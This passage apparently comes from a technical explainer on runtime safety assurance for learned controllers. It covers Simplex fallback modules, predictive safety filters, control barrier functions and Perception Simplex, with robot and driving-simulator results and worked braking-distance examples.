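The same check failed on the real robot when the module predicted only one control step, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. The robot left its permitted range with every fallback, by up to 11 metres. The equations behind the proof omit wheel slip and motor delay, so the module reacted too late for the robot to recover. The team then made the module predict further ahead.

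| Prediction (steps) | Violations on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1 | with every fallback |
| 5 | with every fallback |
| 10 | 3, all with both fallbacks combined |
| 15 | none, largest deviation below 0.69 m |

A longer prediction makes the module intervene earlier, which compensates for the delays the model leaves out. But the team found the right length by experiment, so the real robot's safety depends on a tuned margin as much as on a proof. Jäger and colleagues suggest including slip and delays in the offline calculation instead. At 10 steps, each fallback passed alone but the combination failed, so the additional freedom left less margin for errors in the model.

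Finally, the team let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot around an urban test track, with a prediction of 12 steps. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The fallbacks had to intervene only about once per run, for about a second at most. (This excludes the start and end of each run, where jumps in the planned path triggered interventions.)

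### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex module either accepts the learned command or discards it. A predictive safety filter can also send something in between. At every step, it solves an optimisation problem much like that of MPC:

minimise |u − u_learned|²

subject to the condition that, after u, some sequence of backup commands keeps the plant within its limits and brings it to a state known to be safe. If the learned command already meets the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the filter sends the closest command that does. If the computer finds no solution in time, the filter can continue with the backup sequence from the previous step.

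Suppose the car from the braking example is 42.5 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The car would then need 42.8 metres to stop, so the command is unsafe. A Simplex module would switch to the fallback, which brakes at 5 m/s². A filter would instead reduce the command to 1.2 m/s², the highest acceleration the car can apply for one more step and still stop in time.

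A tenth of a second later, however, the car has only about a centimetre to spare, and the filter must command almost full braking. Making the smallest change at one step can therefore force the filter to make the largest possible change at the next. Filters are more useful where a small correction solves the problem. If a network steers a robot slightly too close to a wall, a filter can turn the wheels by another degree and leave the speed unchanged, while a typical fallback would replace both commands.

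A related kind of filter uses a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states, and keeps its value above zero. This needs no long prediction, but Jäger and colleagues list several drawbacks. Such a function is hard to find for nonlinear plants with limited actuators. A filter that uses only the current state can reach a state with no permitted command, and small fluctuations near the boundary can make the command chatter. The computing time is also hard to bound unless the command enters the plant's equations linearly. Jäger and colleagues preferred Simplex for these reasons, but their design needs hours of computation in advance.

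### Sharing information between learned and safe perception

All of these methods assume that the decision module knows where the obstacles are. In a self-driving car, this information often comes from a neural network, which can miss one. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of the design by Bansal and colleagues, therefore applies the fallback principle to perception. A classical program detects obstacles in the measurements of a lidar, a laser scanner. Its detection is guaranteed for any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least

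k · x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The guarantee implies a maximum speed, since the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If the network misses an obstacle that the classical program detects, the car brakes to a full stop.

The classical program has no information about lane positions, so the car may also stop for an obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces such false alarms by having the two sides exchange information. The safety side can report an overlooked obstacle to the learned planner and request a new plan. The safety side then checks this plan and stops the car only if it is still unsafe. This exchange cannot weaken the guarantee, because the safety side checks every plan before the car follows it.

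Passing information from the learned side to the safety side needs more care, because the safety side then relies on a network. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the information comes from a function that neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on its output. Lane detection meets this condition, so the safety side uses it to choose a response. It brakes fully for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for obstacles in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest.

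They prove that the car remains safe if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, using the lane information is worse than not using it. If each fault has a 50 percent chance of spreading from one function to the next, the risk of an unsafe outcome is 50 percent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 percent with lane information and 75 percent with no safety side.

How often both fail together therefore matters, and the condition does not limit this. In the experiments, both outputs came from the same end-to-end driving network with the same cameras and lidar, so glare or an unfamiliar scene could affect both at once.

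The team tested the use of lane information in CARLA, with ten runs per case and a network that always overlooked the obstacle.

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops when an obstacle was in the next lane. It could not help with an obstacle in the car's own lane, where both safe designs stopped and never finished. For that case, the team tested the request for a new plan in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. No experiment combined lane information with these requests, because the network in CARLA could not accept them.

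The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the CARLA simulation had no other traffic. The simulated lidar measured only twice a second, which would raise the required distance in the braking example from 42 to 50 metres.

### Tight spaces, shared sensors and missing fallbacks

The available space can limit the size of safety margins. In the second test system of Nesti and colleagues, a DDPG network drives a rover through a corridor. As the rover nears an obstacle, the safety side limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it. The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so the team made the zones at the sides smaller than those in front to avoid many false stops. The smaller zones were acceptable because the network never commanded more than 1 m/s. When the team doubled the network's output to simulate an attack, the speed limits took effect and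 the rover still reached the end.

A recoverable set is also only as accurate as the values used to compute it. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 82 metres to stop instead of 42. A module that still uses the dry-road figure hands over 40 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle even though the fallback behaves as verified. Calculating with the worst possible road avoids this, but the fallback then takes over at about twice the necessary distance when the road is dry.

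A separate fallback does not help if the network, the safety module and the fallback all depend on the same faulty measurement. On the rover, the safety side computes three distances from the lidar, and the network steers by the same distances. If the lidar missed a glass door, the network would drive on, the module would detect no danger, and the fallback would not brake. If the lidar overestimates distances by at most 2 metres, raising the threshold from 42 to 44 compensates for the error, but a higher threshold does not help when the lidar misses an obstacle entirely. The tests by Luo and colleagues do not cover a shared fault, because the blocked camera did not affect the autopilot.

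Some tasks have no simple safe fallback. The rover can stop and wait until a person lets it continue, but a car that stops while turning left across traffic may be in the path of an oncoming car, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The fallback must then complete a difficult manoeuvre, such as clearing the intersection or landing, which makes it harder to verify. If no controller can be shown to do this from a given state, that state lies outside every known recoverable set, and a strict decision module would never let the learned controller enter it.
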